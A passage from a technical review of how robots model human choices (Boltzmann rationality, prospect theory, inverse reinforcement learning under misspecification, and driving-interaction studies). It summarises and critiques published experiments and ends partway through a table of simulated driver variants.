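In a chi-square test, the observed choices differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. Finding no significant difference in a sample of 37 is weak evidence that a prediction is right, so Bobu and colleagues added an *equivalence test*. This test succeeds if there is enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the true distribution differs from the predicted one by more than some distance $\varepsilon$. They had no standard for a negligible distance, so they reported the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the test succeeds.

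For a choice between two sides, a distance of $\varepsilon$ means a gap of $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ in the share going left. The test therefore places the true share within about 16 percentage points of the LESS prediction, between 32% and 63%, and within 28 points of the Boltzmann prediction. LESS fits better, but many other rules would also pass the test, including a nested logit between the two extremes.

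The evidence against the Boltzmann model is also weaker than p ≈ 0.01 suggests. The chi-square test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, though it comes from only 40 people. The model actually predicts that the odds of going left in the second group will be a third of those in the first. Allowing for chance in both groups raises the p-value to about 0.08. If people do ignore the extra paths, a study with about 50 people per group would have had an 80% chance of rejecting the Boltzmann prediction by this stricter test.

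For the prediction in this study, the researchers set the densities to 1 and 3 by hand, so the experiment tests whether people group similar paths together, not whether the similarity formula or the rule for $\sigma$ groups them correctly. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand paths over the other two. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to features they hadn't modelled, such as distance from the obstacle. They also describe the choices as simplistic, and participants did not have to walk anywhere.

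The correction also has mixed effects when a robot uses it to infer a reward. In a second study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Bobu and colleagues inferred each person's preferences ten times, with a different random sample of alternative paths each time. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent estimates than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but the difference disappeared at 300. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the study couldn't measure which estimates were more accurate.

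### A certain 20 points or a one-in-five chance of 105

In the duplicates problem, the Boltzmann model gives the wrong odds for equally good options. In a second group of experiments, most people chose the option that the model ranks lower. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked people to stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one was quicker to build and earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. According to a blog post by the Stanford AI Lab, people in preliminary studies chose the stable tower 84% of the time.

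If the reward is the expected number of points, the Boltzmann model gives the stable tower a probability of $1/(1+e^{\beta})$, which is 50% at $\beta=0$ and falls as $\beta$ increases. A negative $\beta$ would fit this question, but the model would then predict that people prefer the worse option in every other question too. In a related driving study by Kwon and colleagues, people chose the better option 93% of the time when it was clearly better.

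The researchers replaced the expected reward with a formula from *cumulative prospect theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. The theory changes both the rewards and the probabilities. A reward $R$ has the subjective value

$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{\alpha} & R \ge 0\\ -\lambda(-R)^{\kappa} & R<0,\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ lie between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make the difference between 100 and 110 points feel smaller than the difference between 0 and 10. If $\lambda$ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains. For gains, a probability $p$ becomes

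$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}},$$

and losses use the same formula with a separate exponent $\delta$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. With several possible gains, the theory ranks them from best to worst. The weight $\pi_i$ of outcome $i$ is the amount by which $w$ rises when that outcome's probability joins the total for all the better ones. The value of an action is then $\sum_i \pi_i\, v(R_i)$, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, and this value goes into the usual Boltzmann formula.

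For the cups, with $\alpha=0.8$ and undistorted probabilities, the stable tower is worth $20^{0.8}\approx 11.0$ and the unstable one $0.2\times105^{0.8}\approx 8.3$. With $\beta=0.61$, the model predicts an 84% chance that a person chooses the stable tower, which matches the preliminary studies.

However, the theory wouldn't have predicted that result in advance. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates were $\alpha=0.88$ and $\gamma=0.61$. With those values, a 20% chance counts as 26%, and the theory values the unstable tower at 15.7 and the stable one at 14.0. The model can represent a preference for the stable tower, but only after someone has observed people choosing it and fitted the parameters to those choices.

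The people who chose the stable tower gave up one point in 21 on average and avoided an 80% chance of getting nothing. An economist could call that perfectly rational for someone who values the first 20 points more than the next 85. On that reading, people do maximise something, and the Boltzmann model goes wrong because its designer assumed they maximise expected points.

The driving study was an online survey of 30 people. Each participant imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a late fee. The survey varied the chance of the light turning red (5% or 95%), what drivers knew about that chance, and whether they had to answer within eight seconds. Most people chose to stop in every condition, though accelerating was the better choice when the light rarely turned red. The two models were about equally accurate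 when the light usually turned red, but the risk-aware model was much more accurate when it rarely did.

That advantage comes partly from the risk-aware model having six parameters, while the Boltzmann model has one. Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had fitted them to, and with only two options, six parameters can match any split. The significance tests don't settle the matter, because they appear to count the 30 sets of parameter values sampled for each model instead of the participants. The test for the online stacking study has 29 degrees of freedom, although 50 people took part. Kwon and colleagues also warn that the risk-aware model could overfit when data are scarce.

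A third study is more convincing because it measured what happened when a robot used the predictions. Ten people built cup towers with a real robot arm and chose the stable tower over the unstable one in 75% of trials. When the arm used the Boltzmann model, it reached for the cup needed for the unstable tower and often got in the person's way. With the risk-aware model, people finished significantly sooner and the arm travelled less far. Kwon and colleagues treat distance travelled as a measure of safety because interference forced the arm to replan. A simple rule that people prefer the stable tower would probably have helped just as much in this task.

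In the survey, most drivers stopped when a red light was unlikely, although the Boltzmann model ranked accelerating above stopping. That error would only slightly delay a car waiting to turn across traffic. The dangerous error is predicting that a driver will stop when she is going to accelerate. Kwon and colleagues tested that case only with simulated drivers, and the risk-aware model again fitted better.

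The main practical difficulty is that the robot needs the reward and probability of every outcome, as the person sees them. The cup task supplied both, with rewards in points, but nobody knows how a pedestrian weighs a few seconds saved against a small chance of being hit. Kwon and colleagues' studies with people covered only single decisions, whereas someone crossing a road makes a series of them.

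### Passing on the right every time

Suppose the two sides of the pillar are equally good and the robot has watched the same person pass on the right four times. The Boltzmann model still gives each side a 50% probability on her fifth trip. If the reward is known, the model's probability for her next action depends only on her current situation, so her earlier actions don't change the prediction (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022, *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*).

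Their alternative is a distribution over *policies*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. If $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that a person can expect from following policy $\pi$, the model assumes

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}.$$

The person keeps the same policy throughout, so each action is evidence about the next. The robot starts with this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches.

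The pillar makes a simple worked example. When both sides are equally good, every policy has the same $J$, and the forecast depends on how the model weights policies before it considers rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.2, which favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation. After the person has passed on the right $n$ times out of $n$, the probability that she will do so again is

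$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{n+0.2}{n+0.4}.$$

It starts at 50% and rises to 86% after one trip, 92% after two and 95% after four.

Inferring a new $\beta$ can't do this. In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, someone takes route A to work for four days although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann model never makes A more likely than B, however low the inferred $\beta$ falls. Updating the reward would work, because the robot could conclude that she likes something about route A, but the example treats the reward as known. Whether she has a habit or an unknown preference makes little difference to predicting day five, but it would matter to a robot trying to help her.

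Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players make and deliver soup together. The task was to predict a player's next action from the game so far, in three kitchens. The Boltzmann model was no more accurate than random guessing in any of them. The policy model did almost as well as a network trained to imitate people from recordings of other games, even though it used only the player's earlier actions in the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

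The comparison puts the Boltzmann model at a slight disadvantage. Laidlaw and Dragan set $\beta$ to 10 for both models, because with any lower value the simulated players earned almost nothing. They did not fit $\beta$ to the human recordings, and a fitted value could hardly do worse than random guessing, since $\beta=0$ is random guessing. Most of the recorded actions were also to do nothing, so a model can score well by predicting that the player will stay put. But when a player kept making the same poor move in a repeated situation, the policy model learned to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a better one.

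The method replaces human data with computation. Laidlaw and Dragan list settings for *Overcooked* that come to about 50 million simulated game steps per training run. They then train a second network to make the forecasts, using games from 50,000 sampled policies. They report that training can be unstable. The reward has to be known or learned elsewhere. They also computed a separate distribution for each kitchen, which a delivery robot couldn't easily do if it entered a new building every hour.

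More recent work supports the idea that people repeat themselves. In *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025), players repeatedly decided how much to contribute, and the self-interested choice was to contribute nothing. Contributions fell over time, but most players changed theirs by less than 5 from one round to the next, and some kept making contributions that the paper counts as less than rational. Some of those players may have been acting out of generosity, which the model leaves out.

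### A beta for each situation

The largest recent test of whether a single $\beta$ is enough for every situation comes from economic games. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 two-player games. Each player chose between two rows of a payoff table without knowing the other player's choice. The probability of choosing a row followed the Boltzmann formula, with a noise coefficient that plays the same role as $\beta$.

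The researchers scored each model on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained directly on the choices gets 100%:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational players (Nash equilibrium) | 24% |
| Boltzmann choice with risk aversion and one noise coefficient for all games | 82% |
| The same kind of model with noise that depends on the game | 96% |
| Noise and depth of reasoning both depend on the game | 97% |

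Letting the noise vary between games closed most of the remaining gap. In the third row, both the player's own noise and the noise she expects from her opponent depend on the game, and Zhu and colleagues found that her own noise mattered more. People were noisier in games that were harder to work out. In a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games, an index of game complexity weakly predicted slower answers and lower confidence (correlations of 0.23 and 0.24). *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an adapted version of this index and reports a correlation of −0.44 between a game's complexity and how often people make the standard choice for it.

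If the same holds on the street, a robot should use a lower $\beta$ at a confusing junction than on an empty pavement, even before anyone does something odd. Fisac and colleagues' drone lowers $\beta$ only after it detects an odd movement. But the difference between the second and third models in the table is a neural network that sets the noise from the payoffs, and Zhu and colleagues needed tens of thousands of choices to train and test their models. These studies include no comparable data from pedestrians. The games also had two clearly different options, so the results don't show how people choose between near-identical paths.

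Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a version for robots. It replaces $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$ of the person's situation $s$, so that a path $\xi$ with cost $c(s)$ at each point has probability

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{s\in\xi}\beta(s)\,c(s)\Big).$$

Only the product $\beta(s)\,c(s)$ appears in the formula, so the robot can't tell whether someone who walks through puddles is bad at avoiding them or doesn't mind getting wet. Lerner recognises that data from one person aren't enough to separate the two, and so assumes that several people share the same costs but differ in their $\beta(s)$. The idea remains untested on people because Lerner did not manage to run the planned experiments.

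Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate $\beta$ for each choice when they train language models on people's comparisons of answers. A second language model estimates the probability $D$ that a comparison reflects a cognitive bias, and the coefficient becomes

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}},$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls as $D$ passes it. A comparison that looks biased gets a $\beta$ near zero and has almost no influence on training. Horter and colleagues report that this makes the trained model less likely to prefer biased answers, but they simulated the biased choices, so this isn't a test of how people choose. The method also suits a different purpose from a robot's. Someone who wants to learn what people really value can ignore a biased choice, whereas a car has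 to predict the choice that the driver will make, biased or not.

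## Inferring goals from a person who plans only a few steps ahead

A robot using the Boltzmann model can infer the wrong reward for a person who plans only a few steps ahead and still explain her choices very well. Its forecasts then stay accurate in familiar surroundings but can fail badly when she goes somewhere new, which is where engineers most want an inferred reward to help.

### The café she doesn't consider

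Suppose a woman can walk two steps to a water fountain, which is worth 1 to her, or eight steps to a café, which is worth 10. She considers only what she can reach within four steps, so she goes to the fountain. The robot doesn't know that she plans this way. It knows the fountain's value, starts out thinking that the café is equally likely to be worth 0, 1 or 10, and uses a Boltzmann model with $\beta=10$. Ignoring the cost of walking, the model gives her choice the probability

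$$P(\text{fountain} \mid r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{10(r-1)}},$$

where $r$ is the café's value. This is almost 1 for $r=0$, 0.5 for $r=1$ and $e^{-90}$ for $r=10$, so a single trip all but rules out the true value. After five trips, the robot gives a 97% probability to the café being worth nothing and 3% to it being worth the same as the fountain. It forecasts that she will choose the fountain next time with a probability of 98.5%, and she does.

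She then visits another building, where a similar fountain and café are each three steps away. She considers both and picks the café. The robot had given that choice a probability of 1.5%, but would have given it 50% if it had ignored the five earlier trips and kept its initial probabilities. Seeing her choose the café once raises the forecast only to 50%, because the earlier trips still rule out a value of 10, so the robot infers that the two places are worth the same to her.

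Inferring $\beta$ as well, as Fisac and colleagues' drone does, wouldn't warn the robot in time. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for $\beta=0.05$ and $\beta=10$, the five trips raise the probability of the higher value to 93%, because her choices look almost perfectly rational for someone with no interest in cafés.

### Simulated people with known biases

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example on a small grid and measures how much harm such errors do across a range of biases. It uses simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so there would be nothing to check the robot's answer against.

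Their simulations start from the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a situation $s$ to a perfectly rational person:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

For each action $a$, she averages over the situations $s'$ that might follow, adding the immediate reward $r$ to the value of what comes later. The discount $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts, and she takes the action with the highest total. Chan and colleagues create eight biases by altering one part of the equation at a time:

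| Part of the equation | Simulated bias |
|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Misjudging how much control she has; optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Reacting differently to gains and losses, and less to each extra unit |
| Adding up rewards | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Weight on the future | Too steep a discount; planning a fixed number of steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and shallower later |

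The main tests used 20 randomly generated environments. Each had ten situations and two actions, and each action led by chance to one of two next situations. Three of the situations carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The robot watched 3, 15 or 30 actions and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so approximations in the inference couldn't cause its errors. Chan and colleagues scored it by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. The score is 0 for a robot that is certain of the right answer and $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$ for one that starts with all 64 equally likely and learns nothing.

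When the robot had the correct model of the bias, every bias except the one about gains and losses had at least one setting that let the robot learn more than it could from a perfectly rational person. This comparison slightly favors the biases, because the researchers chose each bias's best setting using the same data they then used for the significance test.

A person's mistakes can reveal how much she values an option. Suppose she repeatedly chooses between an option worth $\theta>0$ and an option worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, so her choices don't reveal how large $\theta$ is. A Boltzmann person with $\beta=1$ takes it 73% of the time if $\theta=1$ and 88% of the time if $\theta=2$, so a robot that knows $\beta$ can work out $\theta$ from how often she takes it.

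The same thing happened in a driving simulation. A driver wanted to merge into the right lane between two slower cars while keeping close to her target speed. She gave speed one of four weights, and planned three, five or seven steps ahead using model predictive control. The robot knew how far ahead she planned and had to infer the weight:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Quality of driving under the inferred weights |
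|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A robot that learned nothing would have a log loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching the most far-sighted driver. She merged in much the same way whatever weight she gave to speed. The more short-sighted drivers merged if the weight was low, but left the road to overtake if it was high enough. The log loss of 0.690 is about what the robot would get by narrowing four weights down to two.

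The last two columns come from a second method, which looks for a single best set of weights. A similarity of 1 means the weights are in the right proportions. Driving quality is 1 for the best possible trajectory and 0 for going straight at constant speed. Chan and colleagues started this method's search at the true weights, so its results are probably better than a real robot would get.

### What the wrong model costs

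Chan and colleagues then gave the robot a Boltzmann model with $\beta=10$ whatever the person's real bias. The log loss rose sharply in both the random environments and the driving simulation. In their chart, this increase is much larger than the differences between biases. In some cases the robot would have done better to keep its initial probabilities, as in the second building. Short-sightedness therefore helped the robot's inference only when its model accounted for it, and otherwise did great harm.

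The damage depends partly on $\beta$. At $\beta=10$, the robot draws very strong conclusions from each action, and log loss has no upper limit for a confident mistake. A lower $\beta$, or one fitted to each simulated person, would probably have done less harm, but it wouldn't remove the problem in the café example. At $\beta=1$, the robot gives the café a probability of 30% after five trips, compared with 59% if it makes no inference.

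A robot's model of a person's bias doesn't have to be exact to be useful. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. It also did better when it confused the two simplest forms of short-sightedness, which are discounting future rewards steeply and planning only a fixed number of steps ahead.

The café example suggests why. If each extra step multiplies a reward's value by less than about 0.68, the fountain two steps away is worth more than the café eight steps away, but the café is worth more when both are three steps away. The woman plans only a few steps ahead and doesn't discount rewards, yet a robot that assumes a steep discount predicts her correctly in both buildings. A fixed penalty per step wouldn't work as well. It would have to exceed 1.5 to make her prefer the fountain in the first building,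 and at that level the fountain wouldn't be worth walking two steps to reach.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Simulations cover only the biases that someone thought to include. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead work out mathematically which errors a model of behaviour can tolerate. They assume the robot has unlimited data from a person whose behaviour differs from the robot's model. The model tolerates the difference if the robot is still guaranteed to infer a reward equivalent to the true one.

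An inferred reward can be "equivalent" to the true reward in two senses here. The stricter sense requires it to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true reward, while the looser sense requires only that the same policies be best under both.

| Model of the person | Errors tolerated if the full ranking must be right | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
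| Always takes a best action | None | None |
| Boltzmann | A wrong $\beta$ only | Any behaviour in which she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |

Even when the optimality model is correct, it can't recover the full ranking, because a person who always chooses the best option doesn't reveal which of two worse options she would prefer. The Boltzmann model looks much better under the looser standard, which allows noise of almost any shape. But the woman in the first building fails even that standard, because she most often takes an action that isn't the best one for her. The people who mostly chose the stable cup tower also fail it, if expected points are their true reward.

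In Lerner's formula, only the product of $\beta$ and the reward matters, so a robot that assumes a $\beta$ twice the true value infers rewards half as large and makes the same forecasts. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that such a robot also makes the same decisions if it looks for the single most likely reward. This guarantee doesn't cover a robot that averages over possible rewards, starting from fixed probabilities. In the paper's simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cares about could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Including something irrelevant was less dangerous.

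Skalse and Abate also prove that the standard models don't tolerate errors in the discount or in what actions are assumed to lead to, even by the looser standard. Suppose a reward function includes +9 for stepping into a doorway, −1 for each step spent standing there and −10 for leaving. If a person multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.9 per step, entering and leaving at the next step is worth $9 - 0.9\times10 = 0$, and staying longer is also worth zero. These terms then have no effect on her behaviour, so a robot that assumes a discount of 0.9 can't tell whether they belong in her reward function. If her discount is really 0.5, the same visit is worth $9 - 0.5\times10 = 4$, and she might go out of her way to pass through. The two reward functions that the robot can't tell apart therefore imply different behaviour.

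These results concern exact equivalence, and Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount to give nearly correct policies. They also point out that the negative results may not hold if the designer knows that the reward belongs to some narrow set. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

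### Explanations that no behaviour can separate

Watching the woman in the second building would at least show the robot that something was wrong with its account of her. Some ambiguities remain however many buildings it watches her in. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. They then assume that the robot already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. At least four explanations fit that knowledge:

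- She values the café at 10 and plans four steps ahead.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these movements whatever the reward.
- She wants to make exactly the movements she makes, and always succeeds.
- She dislikes both places in proportion to their supposed value, and her planner is the reverse of the one in the sensible explanation, so it picks what she likes least.

Any reward is consistent with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

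Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the second and third contain little else, so they are about as short as possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few symbols, so the fourth is about as simple as the first. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these basic operations don't take much code.

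They also conjecture, based on an informal argument, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how strong each human bias is.

A robot therefore needs some assumption about what people want, or how they plan, that it can't learn from watching them. With the Boltzmann model as that assumption, it can infer a reward, but the reward may be wrong if people don't choose the way the model assumes.

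All four explanations produce identical forecasts, so a car that only has to avoid the woman can use any of them. A robot that is supposed to fetch her something has to choose, and two of the explanations would lead it to bring her nothing or whatever she likes least. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, argues that it makes no practical difference which of two theories a physicist uses if they will always make the same predictions, but that the choice matters when the theories are about someone's preferences.

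### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion but begin with a worst case. They show that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a robot can infer a badly wrong reward even if its model of the person is arbitrarily close to the person's real behavior in every situation. The error in the inferred reward, measured as a squared distance, can exceed half of the largest possible error, even if every action in the data is the one the person was most likely to take.

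The construction gives the person a strong bias towards tiny intervals around exactly the actions that the robot happens to observe. The intervals are so narrow that the bias barely changes her overall behaviour, but the robot sees only actions inside them. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, which seems right, because a real person has no reason to favour a steering angle of 14.2 degrees while avoiding 14.1 and 14.3.

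Their positive result rules such cases out. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then, on average over possible data sets,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, from the person's real behaviour to the robot's model of it. The bound has two conditions. One reward must fit the person's behaviour better than all others, so the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe is excluded from the start. The probabilities of actions must also be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere as the parameters change, by at least an amount $c$. An action that becomes less attractive as some reward grows can't then become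 attractive again.

With $c=1$ and $D=0.02$, the squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error in the parameters is at most 0.2. Halving $D$ lowers that limit by only 29%, because the bound applies to the squared error.

The café example breaks this theorem's conditions, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. In the first building, the woman's choice doesn't depend on the café's value, so the probability of that choice doesn't curve. The model's error is also large, since at the true value the model gives her choice a probability of $e^{-90}$. Hong and colleagues find a three-by-three grid on which moving up is best for low and high values of a reward but not for values in between. A condition that can fail in such a simple navigation problem may well fail for a robot in a crowd. They warn that relying on the bound when it doesn't apply could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without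 knowing it".

They also bound $D$ itself for a person whose discount differs from the one the robot assumes:

$$D \le \frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. Their grid tests have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98. If the person's discount is 0.97, the formula gives $D\le500$. With $c=1$, that permits a squared reward error of 1,000, although the robot considers only rewards from 1 to 4. The theorem gives the right general shape, but it doesn't promise a useful level of accuracy here.

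The case for optimism therefore rests mostly on the experiments. In the grids, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a longer, riskier route to a goal worth 3. The more she undervalued the future, the more she preferred the waypoint and the less accurate the inferred reward became. But small differences in behaviour produced only small errors.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. Players often crashed before moving far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. The robot then had to infer where the pad was, using a mixture of this network and a near-optimal player as its model of the human. Its answer became more accurate as the network's share of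 the mixture grew. This is some evidence that better human models lead to better inferred rewards, but the reward here was a single number, and the researchers improved the robot's model by adding more of the network they had defined as correct, which an engineer modelling real pedestrians can't do.

How much the pessimistic theorems matter for a robot depends largely on how much its designer already knows about the person's reward. Skalse and Abate's main results allow any reward function, but someone crossing a room probably wants to reach one of a few exits. If the designer lists the possible exits and includes the right one, the robot's inference has far fewer ways to go wrong.

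### Recovering a reward and predicting a walk

A robot that only has to stay out of a person's way doesn't need to know her true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar distinction between imitating a person and understanding her preferences. A false reward is fine for imitation if it helps to reproduce what she does. In the driving simulation, the weights inferred from the most far-sighted driver had a similarity of only 0.35 to the true ones, but they still gave 86% of the best possible driving score. Wrong models can lead to good plans in other driving tasks too.

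This tolerance is much less reliable when the surroundings change. Hong and colleagues say the reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is that the robot may have to act where the old behaviour no longer applies. A new starting position does no harm if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward, because a policy covers every position. But Skalse and Abate show that when the same actions have different results, for example because a corridor closes or a pavement ices over, none of the standard models guarantees that the best policies will still match, even when the model of the person is correct.

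If all the held-out trips came from the first building, measuring the robot's errors on them wouldn't expose the problem in the café example. The robot would predict nearly every trip correctly, and a conformal bound calibrated on those trips would be valid for further trips there but wouldn't cover the second building. A rationality model makes it easy to set a new doorway as the person's goal, but the forecast is reliable only if the model is also right about how far ahead she plans. To check this, an engineer has to test the forecasts on people in places that weren't used to fit the reward.

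## Two driving experiments that compare the approaches

Two driving studies ran this kind of test on both a learned reward and a neural network, one by changing the driver and the other by changing the road. The learned reward did better after both changes, partly because of how the researchers set up the comparison. Both studies used simple networks and are now several years old, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest. Current networks still lose accuracy in unfamiliar places, but recent tests provide little evidence about whether a learned reward would do better there.

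### Merging ahead of a simulated driver

An automated car that treats other cars as moving obstacles can do little except stay out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave their car a model in which the other driver plans the best response to whatever the car does, under a reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning. The car could then choose actions based on how the driver would respond. It merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, blocked two lanes to push her into the third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that she would go first. The planner found these manoeuvres by optimising, without anyone programming them as signals. A user study suggests the car could get real people to react as intended.

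In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) asked how useful such a model is compared with a network that learns drivers' reactions from data. Their robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. Another driver is coming up behind. The robot does best if it pulls into the left lane in front of her, because she will make room. If it waits for her to pass, it loses time.

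The driver is a computer program that plans five steps ahead and receives the robot's plan in advance. It chooses the plan with the highest weighted sum of five features, which reward progress and penalise being close to the other car, straying towards the lane edges, steering or accelerating harshly, and leaving the road.

The rationality model uses the same features and the same planning method, so it has to learn only the weights $\theta$:

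$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R;\theta)=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H}\sum_t \theta^{\top}\phi(x_H^t,x_R^t,u_H^t,u_R^t).$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_R$ and $\mathbf{u}_H$ are the plans of the robot and the driver, and $\phi$ is the list of features. This is the best case for a rationality model because it is not misspecified.

The black-box predictor is a network with three layers of 128 units. It takes the recent motion of both cars and the robot's plan, and outputs the driver's plan. Swamy and colleagues first trained both predictors on the driver alone on the road, so that each knew the basics of her driving. They then added encounters between the two cars, which they collected for the network in three different ways:

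| Predictor | Source of the encounters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality model | The robot drives near her at constant speed | Merges in front from the start, then improves |
| Network, "off-policy" | The robot drives near her at constant speed | Doesn't improve |
| Network, "on-policy" | The robot plans with the current network, and the network retrains on what happens | Doesn't improve |
| Network, "idealised" | As on-policy, plus encounters in which the robot plans with the true model of the driver | Matches the rationality model's reward with about ten times the data |

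The tenfold difference in data therefore applies only to the idealised network, which needs recordings that nobody could collect without already knowing how the driver behaves. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging among other people could sometimes be used instead. I also have some doubt about how well the idealised network did, because the paper's text reports that it reached the rationality model's performance, but a figure caption describes it as waiting, on average, for the driver to pass.

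The researchers also tried learning to drive by trial and error, with no model of the driver. This method used several orders of magnitude more data and never performed nearly as well, although it was at a disadvantage because it also lacked a model of how the cars moved.

### Why the network kept waiting

The robot's planner improves a plan by small adjustments. If $\mathcal{R}_R$ is the robot's total reward, it follows the gradient

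$$\frac{d\mathcal{R}_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}+\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}.$$

The last factor is how the driver's forecast plan changes when the robot's plan changes. After training on a driver alone on the road, the network puts this factor close to zero, so it predicts that she would barely brake for another car. The rationality model gives the same forecasts for a lone driver, but its reward includes a penalty for being close to another car, so it predicts that she will make room if the robot moves nearer.

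Constant-speed encounters don't help the network much because the robot hardly affects the driver in them. In the test, the network must predict a much stronger reaction than any in the data, which is an interaction shift.

The on-policy result is more surprising, since retraining on the robot's own encounters is the usual remedy for this problem. To see how it can fail, suppose merging in front is worth 10 to the robot if the driver brakes and −50 if she doesn't, while waiting is worth 4. The robot should merge only if the predicted chance of her braking is above 90%. If the network predicts 5%, the robot waits and records one more driver who had no reason to brake. A thousand more such encounters would not change the prediction.

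Swamy and colleagues point out that better exploration could break this loop. But exploring on a real road would mean pulling in front of people to see whether they brake. The rationality model doesn't require this exploration, which is probably its most useful property in this experiment.

The rationality model's success may have been partly luck. Recordings of a driver alone on a road can't show how much she minds being close to other cars, so they can't have determined the model's weight on that feature, which presumably depended partly on the starting values. Swamy and colleagues concede that the rationality model would have got stuck in the same way as the network if it had started from a different point and seen only encounters in which the robot had no influence on the driver.

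### Eight altered drivers

Real drivers won't match the model, so Swamy and colleagues built eight that don't:

| Driver | What changes |
|---|---|
| Short-sighted | She plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Obstructed view | She can't see cars in her blind spots |
| Lane-predicting | She swerves out of her lane if the robot angles slightly towards it |
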